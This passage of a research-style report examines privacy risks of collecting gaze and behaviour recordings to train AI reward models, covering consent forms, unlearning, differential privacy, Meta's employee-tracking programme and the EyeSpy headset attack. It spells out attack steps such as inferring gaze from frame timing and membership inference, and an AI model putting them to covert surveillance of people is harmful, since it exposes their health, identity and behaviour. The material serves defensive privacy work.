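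3. When someone withdraws, retrain only the model whose group contained their data.

If the data is split into ten equal groups and all of a worker's recordings are in one of them, that worker's withdrawal would require retraining on about a tenth of the data. But the developer has to set up the groups before training starts, and each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate.

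Removing data from large language models is much harder. *MUSE* (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, trying to make them forget books and news articles. Most of the methods reduced how much of this material the models could reproduce, but all but one left severe privacy leaks. The methods often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when deletion requests were repeated. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that storing a model's numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, could restore the forgotten material. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before this step and 83% after it.

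These experiments tested whether models could forget text. In a pipeline like IFLLM's, the language model never receives the gaze data itself, so a worker's eye movements probably cannot be recovered from the model. The worker's typed questions are a greater concern if the developer also trains on them.

A developer should therefore promise only what it can do. It can delete the recording, retrain the reward model and exclude the person's data from later versions. Unless it is prepared to retrain the language model too, it should tell people, before they consent, that it may be unable to remove their data's influence from a finished model.

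Invalid consent has more serious consequences than withdrawn consent, because it may mean the training was unlawful from the start. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can choose a proportionate response, which could include ordering the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. A company that uses someone else's model may also have to check whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully. But if the developer has truly anonymised the model, the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use.

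### Withdrawing after public release

Once a dataset is public, the team can still delete a participant's recording from its own copy and publish a corrected version. Under Articles 17 and 19 of the GDPR, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold the data. But it can't force unknown downloaders to comply, and some of them may already have trained models on the old version.

Removing a withdrawn recording from a published dataset can itself expose the person, because anyone who has both versions can compare them and see which recording disappeared. A team can make this less revealing by publishing deletions together on fixed dates, but withdrawn recordings then stay online longer. Waiting a month or two between recording people and releasing the data is safer because it gives them time to change their minds.

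A team that restricts access to its data can require each recipient to sign an agreement, delete records on request and report back. OASST-ETC is openly available, which would make the same protection difficult to offer.

### A model notice for a webcam study

The notice below is for adults who do paid annotation at home. It assumes webcam images stay on their computers and the team doesn't record mouse activity. Names, dates and periods in square brackets are examples to replace. A longer privacy notice, linked from the page, should give the remaining information that Article 13 requires, such as the legal grounds and any transfer outside the EU. The team should store each person's four answers with their recording, so that nobody later trains on data from someone who agreed only to the study.

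> [University or company] is studying how people choose between two AI-written answers. If you agree, software will use your webcam to estimate where you look on the screen, about ten times a second. The video will stay on your computer. We will receive the screen positions, the answers you choose and the questions you type.
>
> You can't fully control where you look, so the recording may show things you didn't mean to tell us, such as which paragraph held your attention. Researchers have used laboratory eye trackers to predict dyslexia and people's native language, with many mistakes. We don't know how well this would work with a webcam, and future methods may reveal more. We will not try to infer your health, background or emotions.
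>
> You will get the same task and the same pay whatever you choose. If you answer no to question 1, we will not use your webcam. We will treat a blank answer as a no.
>
> 1. Recording: May we read your gaze positions from your device and keep them for [12 months] to study how people compare answers? By choosing yes, you explicitly consent to our storing any information about your health or origin that they may contain. Yes / No
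>
> 2. Training: May we use your gaze positions, including any such information, to train a model that predicts which answers people prefer, and use that model to improve [chatbot]? Yes / No
>
> 3. Sharing: May we test whether software can recognise you from your gaze positions and, if the risk is low, send them under a code to [named laboratory]? The laboratory may use them, including any information about your health or origin, only to study how people read AI-written text. Yes / No
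>
> 4. Public release: May we run the same test and, if the risk is low, publish your gaze positions under a code after [date], without your typed questions? Anyone could copy them and look for information about your health or origin. We could not get the copies back. Yes / No
>
> You can pause the recording at any time. You can withdraw by entering the code [code] at [page]. You don't have to give a reason, and you will keep your pay. We will delete your recording and leave it out of future training, but we may not be able to remove its effect from a model we have already trained. If we have shared or published your recording, we will tell the recipients we know about that you have withdrawn.
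>
> You can send questions to [contact] and complaints to [data protection authority].

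## Removing identity from recordings and trained models

Teams that publish behavioural recordings usually remove the obvious identifiers first. Chang and colleagues stored no video for IFLLM and state that they anonymised the workers' account numbers before releasing the data. This prevents anyone from recognising workers by face or looking them up by account number. But the gaze and mouse positions are unchanged, so the data are still only pseudonymised if someone's movements are distinctive enough to identify them.

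In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues published even more detailed data: raw gaze, fixations and skin conductance from 24 people. The fixation file also contains pupil sizes, with averages ranging from 12 to 18 pixels across the study's eight groups of three. Some of that variation may come from how far people sat from the eye tracker, but it could still help to tell participants apart. Each set of 45 prompts went to only three people, so someone who remembers a single question that a friend answered can narrow the candidates from 24 to three.

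Researchers have developed methods that go further, mostly for virtual reality headsets that pass gaze data to apps. Nobody appears to have tested them on predicting preferences, so the losses in usefulness reported here come from other tasks, such as identifying the type of document someone is reading.

### Why the attacker must train on protected data

Researchers usually test a method for removing identity by running identification software on the recordings before and after protection. The result can be misleading if the software was trained only on unprotected recordings, since it may fail just because the protected ones look different. An attacker could train new software on protected recordings, either by downloading the protected dataset or by applying the same published method to recordings they already have.

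In *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, a neural network predicted where people would look 100 milliseconds later, with an average error of 4.3 degrees. Adding noise to the test recordings raised the error to 9.5 degrees, but retraining the network on noisy recordings lowered it to 5.4 degrees. Identification software could adapt to noise in the same way.

Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, tried to predict the gender of 20 people from their eye movements as they read. Once they added enough noise to the recordings, software trained on clean data did no better than chance. It took about twice as much noise to have the same effect on software trained on noisy data.

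### Keeping only summaries

Replacing the full log with totals and averages is the simplest way to protect people, but a short summary can still identify someone. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) tested this with headset images of 36 people's eyes. They simulated a camera without a lens, which records a pattern nobody would recognise as an eye. They compressed the pattern in several ways and trained software to identify people from each version.

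| What the attacker receives from one image | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image of the eye | 97.7% |
| Pattern from the simulated lensless camera | 96.7% |
| 192 numbers from a neural network | 94.3% |
| The same numbers compressed to eight | 93.2% |
| Eight numbers from a network trained separately to predict gaze | 77.5% |
| Exact gaze direction | 72.6% |
| One cell of a grid with 128 cells | 38.1% |
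| Guessing | 2.8% |

Two of these versions contain eight numbers each, but their identification rates differ by about 16 percentage points, so a team can't judge how identifiable people are from a summary by its length alone.

These rates probably reflect the recording session more than the people. Each person's images came from one continuous sequence, and six numbers describing the position and brightness of the eye in the image were enough to identify 95.5% of them. The software may have learned how the headset sat on each person's face that day. Gaze directions have a similar problem, because the typical person looked at only two cells of the grid. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could recognise the same people a week later.

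How a team summarises many measurements also affects how easily people can be identified. In a separate test, the software identified 34% of people from one grid cell, and this rose to 40% when it used a count of how often they looked at each cell across 25 images. With exact directions, the rate fell from 56% for one image to 42% for the average of 25.

### Thinning, rounding and adding noise

Some uses require a full sequence of positions. For these, the streaming study compared three ways of making the sequence less precise. The table gives results for 18 people who each viewed 50 panoramic images in a headset. The last column shows the typical error each method introduced into measurements of how long someone looked at an object.

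| Change to the recording | Correctly identified | Error in viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | none |
| Keep one reading in three | 79% | 6 milliseconds |
| Round positions to a grid with cells about 6 degrees wide | 48% | 247 milliseconds |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees | 30% | 36 milliseconds |
| Guessing | 5.6% | not applicable |

Keeping one reading in three, which cut the rate from 60 readings per second to 20, made people only slightly harder to identify. Adding noise worked best, but software still identified people 30% of the time, five times as often as guessing would. It is unclear whether the researchers retrained that software on noisy recordings. If they didn't, retrained software might identify people more often.

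An attacker can also remove much of the noise by averaging readings. If someone's eyes rest on one spot for a quarter of a second, a tracker taking 60 readings per second records 15 of them. If each reading has its own random error of 10 degrees, averaging all 15 reduces the error to 10 / √15 = 2.6 degrees. Steil and colleagues therefore warn against adding noise to raw gaze and recommend adding it to summary features instead.

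Noise on this scale would also cause more trouble for reading than for panoramas. At 60 centimetres from a screen, 10 degrees covers more than 10 centimetres, which makes it impossible to tell which word someone was reading and might even make it unclear which of two answers they were reading.

### Hiding each person in a group

A dataset is k-anonymous if each person's record is indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. David-John, Butler and Jain (2022), in *For Your Eyes Only*, adapted this idea to eye movements:

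1. Software divides each recording into parts and describes each part with a list of features, such as the length of a fixation or the speed of a saccade.
2. It randomly divides the participants into groups of k.
3. For each image or text that they viewed, it averages the first list from everyone in the group, then the second, and so on.
4. It releases each average k times, once under each member's code.

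The groups stay the same from one image to the next. If they changed, an attacker could look for the one person that several groups have in common.

The researchers tested the method on seven virtual reality datasets with between 13 and 130 people. Before protection, software identified all 18 people in the panorama dataset. After protection with groups of eight, it was right 5.6% of the time, the same as guessing. But an attacker who could match a recording to the right group would be right one time in eight, or 12.5%. The software in this test apparently couldn't find the right group, but stronger software might. The test may also have been harder for the software because the researchers trained it on protected data but tested it on raw recordings.

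Software could still use the averages to tell whether someone was reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. It was right more than 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Preferences are much harder to preserve. Everyone in a group must have read the same text, which rules out IFLLM because its workers asked their own questions. In OASST-ETC, at most three people read each answer, so k could not exceed three. Those readers were unanimous on only 107 of the 326 pairs, so the averages would often mix the gaze of people who preferred different answers. The document test didn't have this problem because everyone in a group read the same kind of document.

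David-John and colleagues also tried releasing artificial data under a rule called plausible deniability. Software generates a new list of features and releases it only if at least k − 1 other lists in the original data could have produced it with similar probability. Identification fell to the level of guessing, but document recognition also fell, to about 53%. One likely reason is that the software generated each feature separately, which destroys the relationships between them. It could, for example, pair one reader's long fixations with another reader's fast saccades.

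### What differential privacy guarantees

Grouping also fails against an attacker who has the original values of seven people in a group of eight, because they can work out the eighth from the average. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any one person's data can change a released result, whatever the attacker already knows.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to produce a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

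P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller privacy budget, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The budget also limits how reliably an attacker can identify the real dataset. Suppose the attacker knows that it is either D or D′, with equal probability. *Gaze3P* (Elfares, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) shows that after seeing the result, the attacker can be right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5.

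A common way to meet the definition is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change one person's data could make to the result, divided by ε.

Suppose a team wants to know how long people spend reading an answer. It caps each reading time at 60 seconds, so replacing one person's time can change a value by at most 60 seconds. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of √2 × 60, or about 85 seconds. If someone read for 20 seconds, the released value might well be −40 or 100, which is too noisy to measure that person's reading time.

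The average is still useful because the errors largely cancel out. The noise gives it an error of 85 / √10,000 = 0.85 seconds with 10,000 people, but about 11 seconds with 59, the number in IFLLM.

If people trust the team with their exact times, the team can calculate the true average and then add noise once. One person among 59 can change the average by only about one second, so the error drops to about 1.4 seconds. The published average is just as private, but the team holds everyone's exact times.

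Privacy budgets add up across releases. If the team releases a noisy reading time for each of 20 answers, with ε = 1 each time, the total for each person is ε = 20, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. An attacker could also average the 20 values, reducing the noise from 85 seconds to 19. To keep the total at ε = 1, the team would have to use ε = 0.05 for each answer and add noise with a scale of 1,200 seconds.

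### Why a sequence of readings needs more noise

The same problem is much worse for gaze, because each reading closely resembles the one before it. If a team adds fresh noise to every reading, an attacker can average neighbouring readings to cancel out the noise and recover the gaze position. Averaging 100 nearly identical readings reduces the noise to a tenth.

Summary features can be just as repetitive. Steil and colleagues calculated theirs over 30-second windows of reading, starting a new window every half second, so each set of features shared 29.5 seconds of data with the next.

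A privacy budget that covers a single reading is therefore a poor measure of how well the person is protected. The team has to count everything it releases about each person. Steil and colleagues counted the whole sequence of each feature, and kept only one window in ten so they could add less noise.

However, they set the budget separately for each of 52 features. At ε = 15 per feature, software identified the 20 participants 6.4% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. The total budget was 15 × 52 = 780, and e^780 has 339 digits, so the formal guarantee is meaningless. The only evidence that the method protected people is that these particular attacks failed, and the researchers had trained the identification software only on data without added noise. They also based the amount of noise on the smallest and largest values in the participants' data, which further weakens the guarantee.

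At this level of noise, document recognition was about 70% accurate when the software trained on clean data and 55% when it trained on noisy data. David-John and colleagues got worse results with the same type of noise on the same recordings. Accuracy was already at chance at ε = 20 per feature, and they needed ε = 2 to hide people's identities. Even that adds up to 104 over all 52 features. The difference may be because they apparently didn't thin out the data first.

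### Setting a different budget for each person

Some people care more about privacy than others, so a single privacy budget may add more noise than many of them want. Elfares and colleagues tried to set budgets according to how private a person considers what they are looking at. They asked 100 people to rate images from 1 (very private) to 7 (very safe), trained models to predict the ratings, and converted each rating into a budget between ε = 0.1 and ε = 5.

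One version spaces the ratings evenly by the attacker's possible advantage over guessing, which is (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1). This advantage is about 0.05 at the strictest budget and 0.99 at the loosest. The middle rating, 4, has an advantage of 0.52, or ε = 1.15.

In tests on models that predict what someone is searching for, one scored 0.68 without noise and 0.38 when everyone got the strictest privacy budget. It scored between 0.58 and 0.63 with budgets based on the ratings, and 0.55 with random budgets. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving many people weaker protection, and only a little from matching their wishes.

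The predictions are also unreliable. From gaze alone, a model trained on all participants predicted the right rating 34% of the time, and models fitted to individuals were right 52% of the time. A wrong prediction could give someone too little protection for the data they care about. The budget can also reveal what a person considers private, so a team that uses this method shouldn't publish the budget. Asking annotators directly would be simpler and would require no gaze data.

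### Filtering out identity with a neural network

Another option is to train a neural network to remove the details that distinguish one person from another. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* tests a network whose first half compresses a short piece of a gaze recording into a few numbers and whose second half reconstructs the recording from them. Because so few numbers can't capture everything, the network tends to keep the general path of the eyes and lose details specific to the person. Adding noise to the numbers hides more of those details.

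The researchers trained the filter on one group of people and tested it on 105 others, who followed a jumping dot in two sessions. They also retrained the identification software for each level of protection, which made the test tougher than those of the other methods.

| Version of the recording | Correctly identified | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 9.4% |
| Compressed and reconstructed | 34.3% | 23.8% |
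| With moderate noise | 14.3% | 30.8% |
| With strong noise | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Guessing | 0.95% | 50% |

Compression removed most of the identifying information. But even with strong noise, the software identified 11 of the 105 people, compared with about one by guessing. The researchers suggest that differences in timing, such as people's reaction times, may explain this, because the filter changes where the eyes appear to look but not when they move.

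The filtered data still seemed useful for predicting gaze. With strong noise, another network's average error in predicting where the eyes would be 60 milliseconds later fell from 1.82 degrees to 1.41. Such predictions matter for drawing images in a headset, but much less for studying reading. Strong noise shifted positions by about one degree, or one centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away, which is enough to move a fixation to another word or line. It also blurred short saccades and small fixations, which researchers need to measure how long people spend on each word.

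Hiding someone's identity also doesn't necessarily hide their health or native language. Of the methods above, only the one from Steil and colleagues includes a test of whether software can still predict a personal trait, in this case gender. A team that promises to protect other traits needs to test each one separately.

### What a trained reward model can reveal

A company may keep its recordings private but share a model trained on them. Someone who can use the model may be able to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. This is called membership inference, and it works because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones.

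Suppose an attacker has a record of one annotator's gaze features and choice between two answers. The attacker enters the features into the reward model and compares the two answers' scores. On pairs the model has never seen, the preferred answer might typically lead by half a point, which corresponds to a 62% predicted probability that it is preferred. If it leads by three points on this pair, which corresponds to 95%, the pair was probably in the training data.

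A random forest like IFLLM's could be especially vulnerable to this attack. Each tree typically trains on a random sample containing about 63% of the pairs, and common software lets the tree grow until it fits them perfectly. The forest would then predict almost all of its training pairs correctly and with high confidence, but only about 64% of new pairs correctly. Smaller trees would reveal less. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on IFLLM.

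The attacker must already have the person's features, so this is a smaller risk than publishing the recordings. The attacker learns that the person took part, which could still be sensitive if, for example, the project recruited only people with dyslexia.

In a pipeline like IFLLM's, the aligned language model is trained on text and predicted preferences but not on gaze data. An attacker with both this model and the copy from before preference training could measure how much the training raised the probability of one answer to a question relative to another. A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data, and its direction shows which answer the reward model favoured. If the question contained personal details, the attacker might be able to tell who asked it. Removing such details from the text before training would therefore protect people more than adding noise to their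 gaze data.

### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers can also apply differential privacy to the training itself. For a neural network, the usual method repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how each person's data would change the model's parameters.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the changes, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the model.

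Developers often apply the privacy limit to each training example instead of each person. In IFLLM, the most active workers probably judged about 20 side-by-side pairs each, so a limit per pair would protect them much less than the stated privacy budget implies.

No published study seems to have measured how much private training would reduce the performance of a reward model that uses gaze. The search experiments by Elfares and colleagues suggest that the drop could be large, since one model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.38 under the strictest privacy budget.

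A simple calculation for IFLLM points the same way. Instead of training the forest privately, a developer could randomly reverse some of its predictions before using them to train the language model. To give each predicted preference a budget of ε = 1, the developer would keep 73% of the predictions and reverse the other 27%. If the forest is right 64% of the time, the accuracy after this step is

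0.64 × 0.73 + 0.36 × 0.27 = 56%

This is almost the same as the 55% that a model achieved from the text alone. The developer knows how often it reversed the predictions and could allow for this in training, but would need far more data to recover the lost accuracy. Each worker's budget would also grow with every pair they judged. With a few dozen workers, strong formal privacy would probably cancel out the benefit of recording their behaviour.

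### Leaving the recording on the person's device

The developer can avoid many of these problems by never receiving the recording. The streaming study proposes a "gatekeeper", software in the headset or browser that keeps the raw gaze data and answers only limited requests. An app could request the total time someone looked at a certain rectangle, for example, but not every position of their eyes. For a chatbot, the gatekeeper could report that someone looked at one answer for 20 seconds and the other for 35.

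IFLLM already does part of this, because WebGazer estimates gaze on the worker's own computer. The next step would be to calculate the summary features there too and delete the positions as soon as the worker finishes the task. Calibration data could also stay on the device. Vimalkanth and Mitra report that, in a separate experiment, a model that kept each person's calibration data on their own device estimated gaze with an error of only 1.42 degrees.

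A developer could go further and run the reward model on the device. The device would send one number per pair, the probability that the person preferred the first answer, instead of hundreds or thousands of positions. But the developer would still need recordings from some people to train the reward model, and couldn't easily check why the model made a mistake.

Another approach, federated learning, trains a shared model on many devices. Each device calculates an update from its own data and sends only the update. Updates can still reveal information about that data, so developers often add differential privacy, which further reduces accuracy.

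All these arrangements depend on who controls the software. If the gatekeeper is a script on the developer's website, the developer can change it, and few workers could tell. A gatekeeper built into the browser or operating system would be more trustworthy, as long as its maker doesn't also want the data.

Leftover files can also undermine the protection. In the lensless study, the researchers split each gaze direction into a grid cell, which the device would release, and an offset from the cell's centre, which would stay on the device. The offset alone identified people 62% of the time, compared with 38% for the cell. A developer that releases only rounded positions must therefore also keep the offsets out of error reports and backups.

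### Whether coarse features are enough to predict preferences

IFLLM's most accurate reward model used only 50 summary features for each pair, and a much smaller set might work nearly as well. For example, a team might keep each answer's reading time, rounded to the nearest five seconds, and the furthest point reached, rounded to the nearest tenth of the text. This is an inference, because nobody has tested such a small set on IFLLM or measured how well even the 50 features identify people.

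Some features that look harmless could also undo the protection. IFLLM's features include the character counts of the question and both answers. Few conversations are likely to share all three counts, so anyone who has the text could use them to match the features to their conversation, including whatever the worker typed. Keeping only a rounded ratio of the two answers' lengths would make this much harder.

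Coarse features also become more revealing as they accumulate. A worker's reading time on one answer depends heavily on the topic, but over 40 tasks these differences largely average out. The uncertainty in the worker's average falls to about a sixth of that for a single task, which may be enough to distinguish a slow reader from a fast one. A team can make this harder by giving every task a new random code in the version it shares. It would keep the original worker codes privately for as long as it needs them to handle deletion requests and test the model on new people.

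A team could find out how few features it needs by training reward models with 50, 10 and 5 features, and training new identification software on each set. If 5 features predict preferences about as well as 50 and make people harder to recognise, the team has no reason to keep the other 45.

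## How recordings are misused or exposed, and how to limit it

However much a team removes from its recordings, it has to store what remains, and unauthorised people may gain access to it. This happened at Meta in 2026 with a programme that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it was installing tracking software on their work computers for its Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted to teach AI agents to use a computer. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the internal announcement gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of what models still handled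 badly. The recordings were therefore examples for a model to learn from, not implicit feedback about which answers people preferred.

Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, reports that employees who asked about opting out got the reply "No, there is no opt-out on your work-provided laptop." Meta promised not to use the data to assess their performance. But it was also cutting about a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared they were training their replacements. Others worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme.

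*Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (Allwork.Space, 2026) includes details that Reuters published in late May from internal documents. Meta's click-tracking software was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites, and some employees said it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. One employee analysed the log files and concluded that the software also recorded copied text and web page addresses, and stored them unencrypted. Meta called these conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss them in detail.

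Meta made some concessions on 2 June. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a memo that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. According to heise's *After protests*, recording restarted automatically after each pause. The memo also said strict controls allowed only a few engineers to access the raw data.

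Sixteen days later, Meta discovered that this was wrong. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* cites a Meta engineer as saying that anyone in the company could have opened databases of MCI recordings. Meta fixed the problem within four hours, but the fix didn't last. The exposed data reportedly included private conversations. It also included tax and medical information, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Meta suspended the programme on 22 June and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

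In mid-September, Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that MCI was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it permanently and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

### Whether the programme reached Europe

Meta installed the software only on US employees' computers, but it told staff that the software would also capture emails and chat messages that colleagues in other countries sent to those employees. A European employee's messages could therefore be collected even if that employee didn't have the software.

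Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, told Reuters that even this indirect collection could break the GDPR. People had written the messages to do their jobs, and Sardeli considers AI training incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU, that neither EU employees' data nor screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". But the GDPR also covers personal data that a company collects as a side effect. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for an investigation, but the regulator does not appear to have announced one.

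The GDPR doesn't ban recording employees' keystrokes outright, but an employer would need a legal ground and would have to show that the recording was necessary. That would be very difficult for a programme as broad as MCI. Carolan writes that EU privacy law doesn't permit this kind of surveillance, but heise is more accurate in referring to significant legal hurdles.

### What carries over to alignment projects

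An alignment project would usually collect much less than MCI did. It doesn't need private messages or screenshots, which account for much of the harm the exposure could have caused. But both involve mouse movements and keystrokes, and employed annotators would find it as hard to refuse as Meta's staff did.

To protect employees' identities, Meta said it would "dissociate" the recordings from identifying information, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete any individual's data. But a recorded tax document or private conversation can still identify someone, so employees lost the ability to have their data deleted and still weren't anonymous. Participants in an alignment project would have the same problem if it destroyed its list of names but kept the questions they typed.

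The exposure also shows why a team should test its access limits instead of relying on a description of them. Before recording anyone, it can try to open the files from an ordinary employee's account, then repeat the test every week. It should also rehearse stopping the collection, because Quartz (2026) reports that MCI was still recording some users on the afternoon Meta announced the pause.

Under the GDPR, unauthorised access can be a personal data breach even if everyone involved works for the same company. The controller must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A log of who opened each file would help the controller judge how serious the breach was.

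### Using recordings to judge workers

Employers have already misused sensitive information about their staff. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a German service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses and family lives and used them in employment decisions. The practice became known when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours. Carolan notes that employers commonly use surveillance to manage warehouse workers, content moderators and gig workers.

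No public case of misuse or exposure appears to involve gaze recorded for alignment. Researchers have shown that eye movements can partly reveal how well a person reads English, and a company could use the same methods to rank its annotators. Whether any company would do this is conjecture, but one that already had the recordings wouldn't need to collect new data.

Misuse of recordings is most likely to start with quality control. Projects need to remove careless work, as Chang and colleagues did. But webcam gaze is often inaccurate, so if a company also rejected workers whose gaze data suggested they hadn't read the answers, it would sometimes refuse to pay honest workers because of a badly placed lamp. A fairer rule is that the team can use gaze data to leave a recording out of the analysis, but the data can never affect the worker's pay or approval rating.

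The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation forbids using personal data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting them. Separate storage makes this rule harder to break. The company should keep the recordings on a system that line managers and the personnel department can't access, and give the list of names to someone who can't open the recordings. An access log should record who opened which file and why, and someone outside the team should read it every month. The log makes misuse easier to discover, although it doesn't prevent misuse by people with permission to open the files.

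The EU may later adopt specific rules on managing workers with AI. Carolan reports that the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals on this in December 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission said it was considering a law on job quality that might cover the use of AI to manage workers.

### Selling or sharing recordings

Companies have sold detailed records of people's behaviour. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission required the security company Avast to pay $16.5 million because its subsidiary had sold users' browsing histories, which Avast had collected through software it advertised as protecting privacy. Data can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, and its customers' genetic data was sold with the business.

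In alignment research, recordings have spread through open sharing rather than sales. Robot researchers reused another team's EEG data, which seems harmless but shows that recordings can soon be used for purposes that nobody mentioned to the participants. It is still conjecture that an insurer or advertiser would buy annotators' gaze data.

The usual control is a contract. It should:

- name the permitted purpose and the people who will have access
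- forbid the recipient to identify anyone, infer undisclosed traits or pass the recordings on
- set a deletion date and require the recipient to confirm the deletion in writing
- require it to delete a person's data promptly if they withdraw
- say what happens if the recipient is sold or becomes insolvent.

A contract binds only those who sign it, and breaches are hard to detect. A team can make leaks easier to trace by adding a few different fictitious participants to each recipient's copy of the data. If recordings from those participants appear elsewhere, the team will know whose copy leaked. The team must tell recipients that the copies contain fictitious records, and remove these records when someone needs exact results, since they would distort the research.

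Controlling access to the data is safer than relying on contracts alone. With gated release, the team publishes only overall results and lets researchers apply for more. Approved researchers might receive summary features. Those who need full recordings could run their programs on the team's server and take away results but no individual records. At least one person with no stake in the project's success should help decide on applications.

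Small laboratories may lack the time or legal staff to apply for gated data, and independent researchers find it harder to check published results when the data is gated. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for raw gaze, because nobody can withdraw a file once it is public. The case for open release is much stronger for coarse features that have passed an identification test.

### Demands from courts and police

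A promise to delete data may conflict with a court order. In May 2025, a US court hearing newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

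Police have also used recordings from the body. In 2017, prosecutors in Ohio charged a man with arson after investigators obtained data from his pacemaker. A cardiologist thought the man's heart rate made his account of escaping the fire very unlikely.

No court appears to have demanded gaze or mouse recordings from an alignment project. If one did, the recordings might be used to show whether someone was at their computer at a certain time, or whether they had looked at a particular paragraph. Webcam recordings would be unreliable for showing which paragraph someone looked at, but a jury might not realise how large the errors can be.

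The most dependable protection against a legal demand for recordings is to keep little data. If a project records people continuously and deletes positions after 30 days, a demand can reach about a month of data, compared with a year if it keeps them for 12 months. Deletion has to be automatic and include backups. It also has to happen before a demand arrives, because deleting evidence afterwards can be a crime.

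Researchers in the US can also obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health for suitable health-related research, which lets them refuse many demands for data that identify participants. In the EU, Article 48 of the GDPR limits the effect of orders from courts outside the EU, but not from those inside it. Neither protection is complete, so a consent form shouldn't say that nobody outside the team will ever see a recording.

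### Apps that infer gaze without permission

Some virtual reality headsets make apps ask before they can read the eye tracker, and Apple's Vision Pro gives apps no continuous gaze data at all. In May 2026, Maynard and colleagues demonstrated a way around such limits. It exploits a technique called foveated rendering, in which the headset saves computing power by drawing only the area around the user's gaze in full detail. An object therefore takes longer to draw if the user is looking at it. Their attack, EyeSpy, works like this:

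1. The app creates an invisible object that takes a lot of work to draw and is as tall as the user's view. It sweeps the object from left to right in half a second.
2. It logs how long each frame takes to draw. Apps can normally read this figure without permission, because developers use it to find performance problems.
3. It looks for the slowest frame, which shows when the object crossed the user's gaze. If this happened 0.2 seconds into the sweep, the user was looking about 40% of the way across.
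4. It sweeps a second object from bottom to top to estimate the height of the gaze.

The software then corrects for the short delay between the object crossing the victim's gaze and the frame time rising. It learns the correction from other people's recordings, so the attacker never needs the victim's true gaze data.

Fifteen people wore a Meta Quest Pro and looked around a virtual street for a minute while the attack ran. The app estimated one gaze position per second, with an average error of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 degrees vertically. At two metres, 4.4 degrees is about 15 centimetres, which is precise enough to tell which of several posters someone is looking at but much too coarse to follow their reading. The frame rate limits the precision. At about 70 frames per second, a half-second sweep takes 35 frames, so an object crossing a 108-degree view jumps about three degrees per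 frame.

The participants didn't report significantly more visual faults during the attack than during a minute without it. The attack also worked on a second headset, the Varjo XR-4, with similar errors. The researchers didn't test the Vision Pro, although it meets the conditions for the attack. They also didn't use the estimated positions to infer anything about the participants. The danger of secret profiling is therefore plausible but unproven, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the attack outside a laboratory.

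Headset makers are in the best position to stop this attack. Maynard and colleagues built a detector for the regular slowdowns the sweeps cause. On one-second stretches of headset data, it had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. But an attacker could avoid detection by varying the timing of the sweeps. Weakening foveated rendering also helps. In a test on one person, reducing the effect to a tenth of its normal strength raised the attack's horizontal error from 2.8 to 9.3 degrees.

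Varjo told the researchers that the attack didn't fit its security model, because its customers are businesses and laboratories that should run only approved software on isolated computers. Meta didn't reply. An alignment team that uses headsets can follow Varjo's advice by installing only the team's own app, and can turn off eye-tracked rendering when the study doesn't need it.

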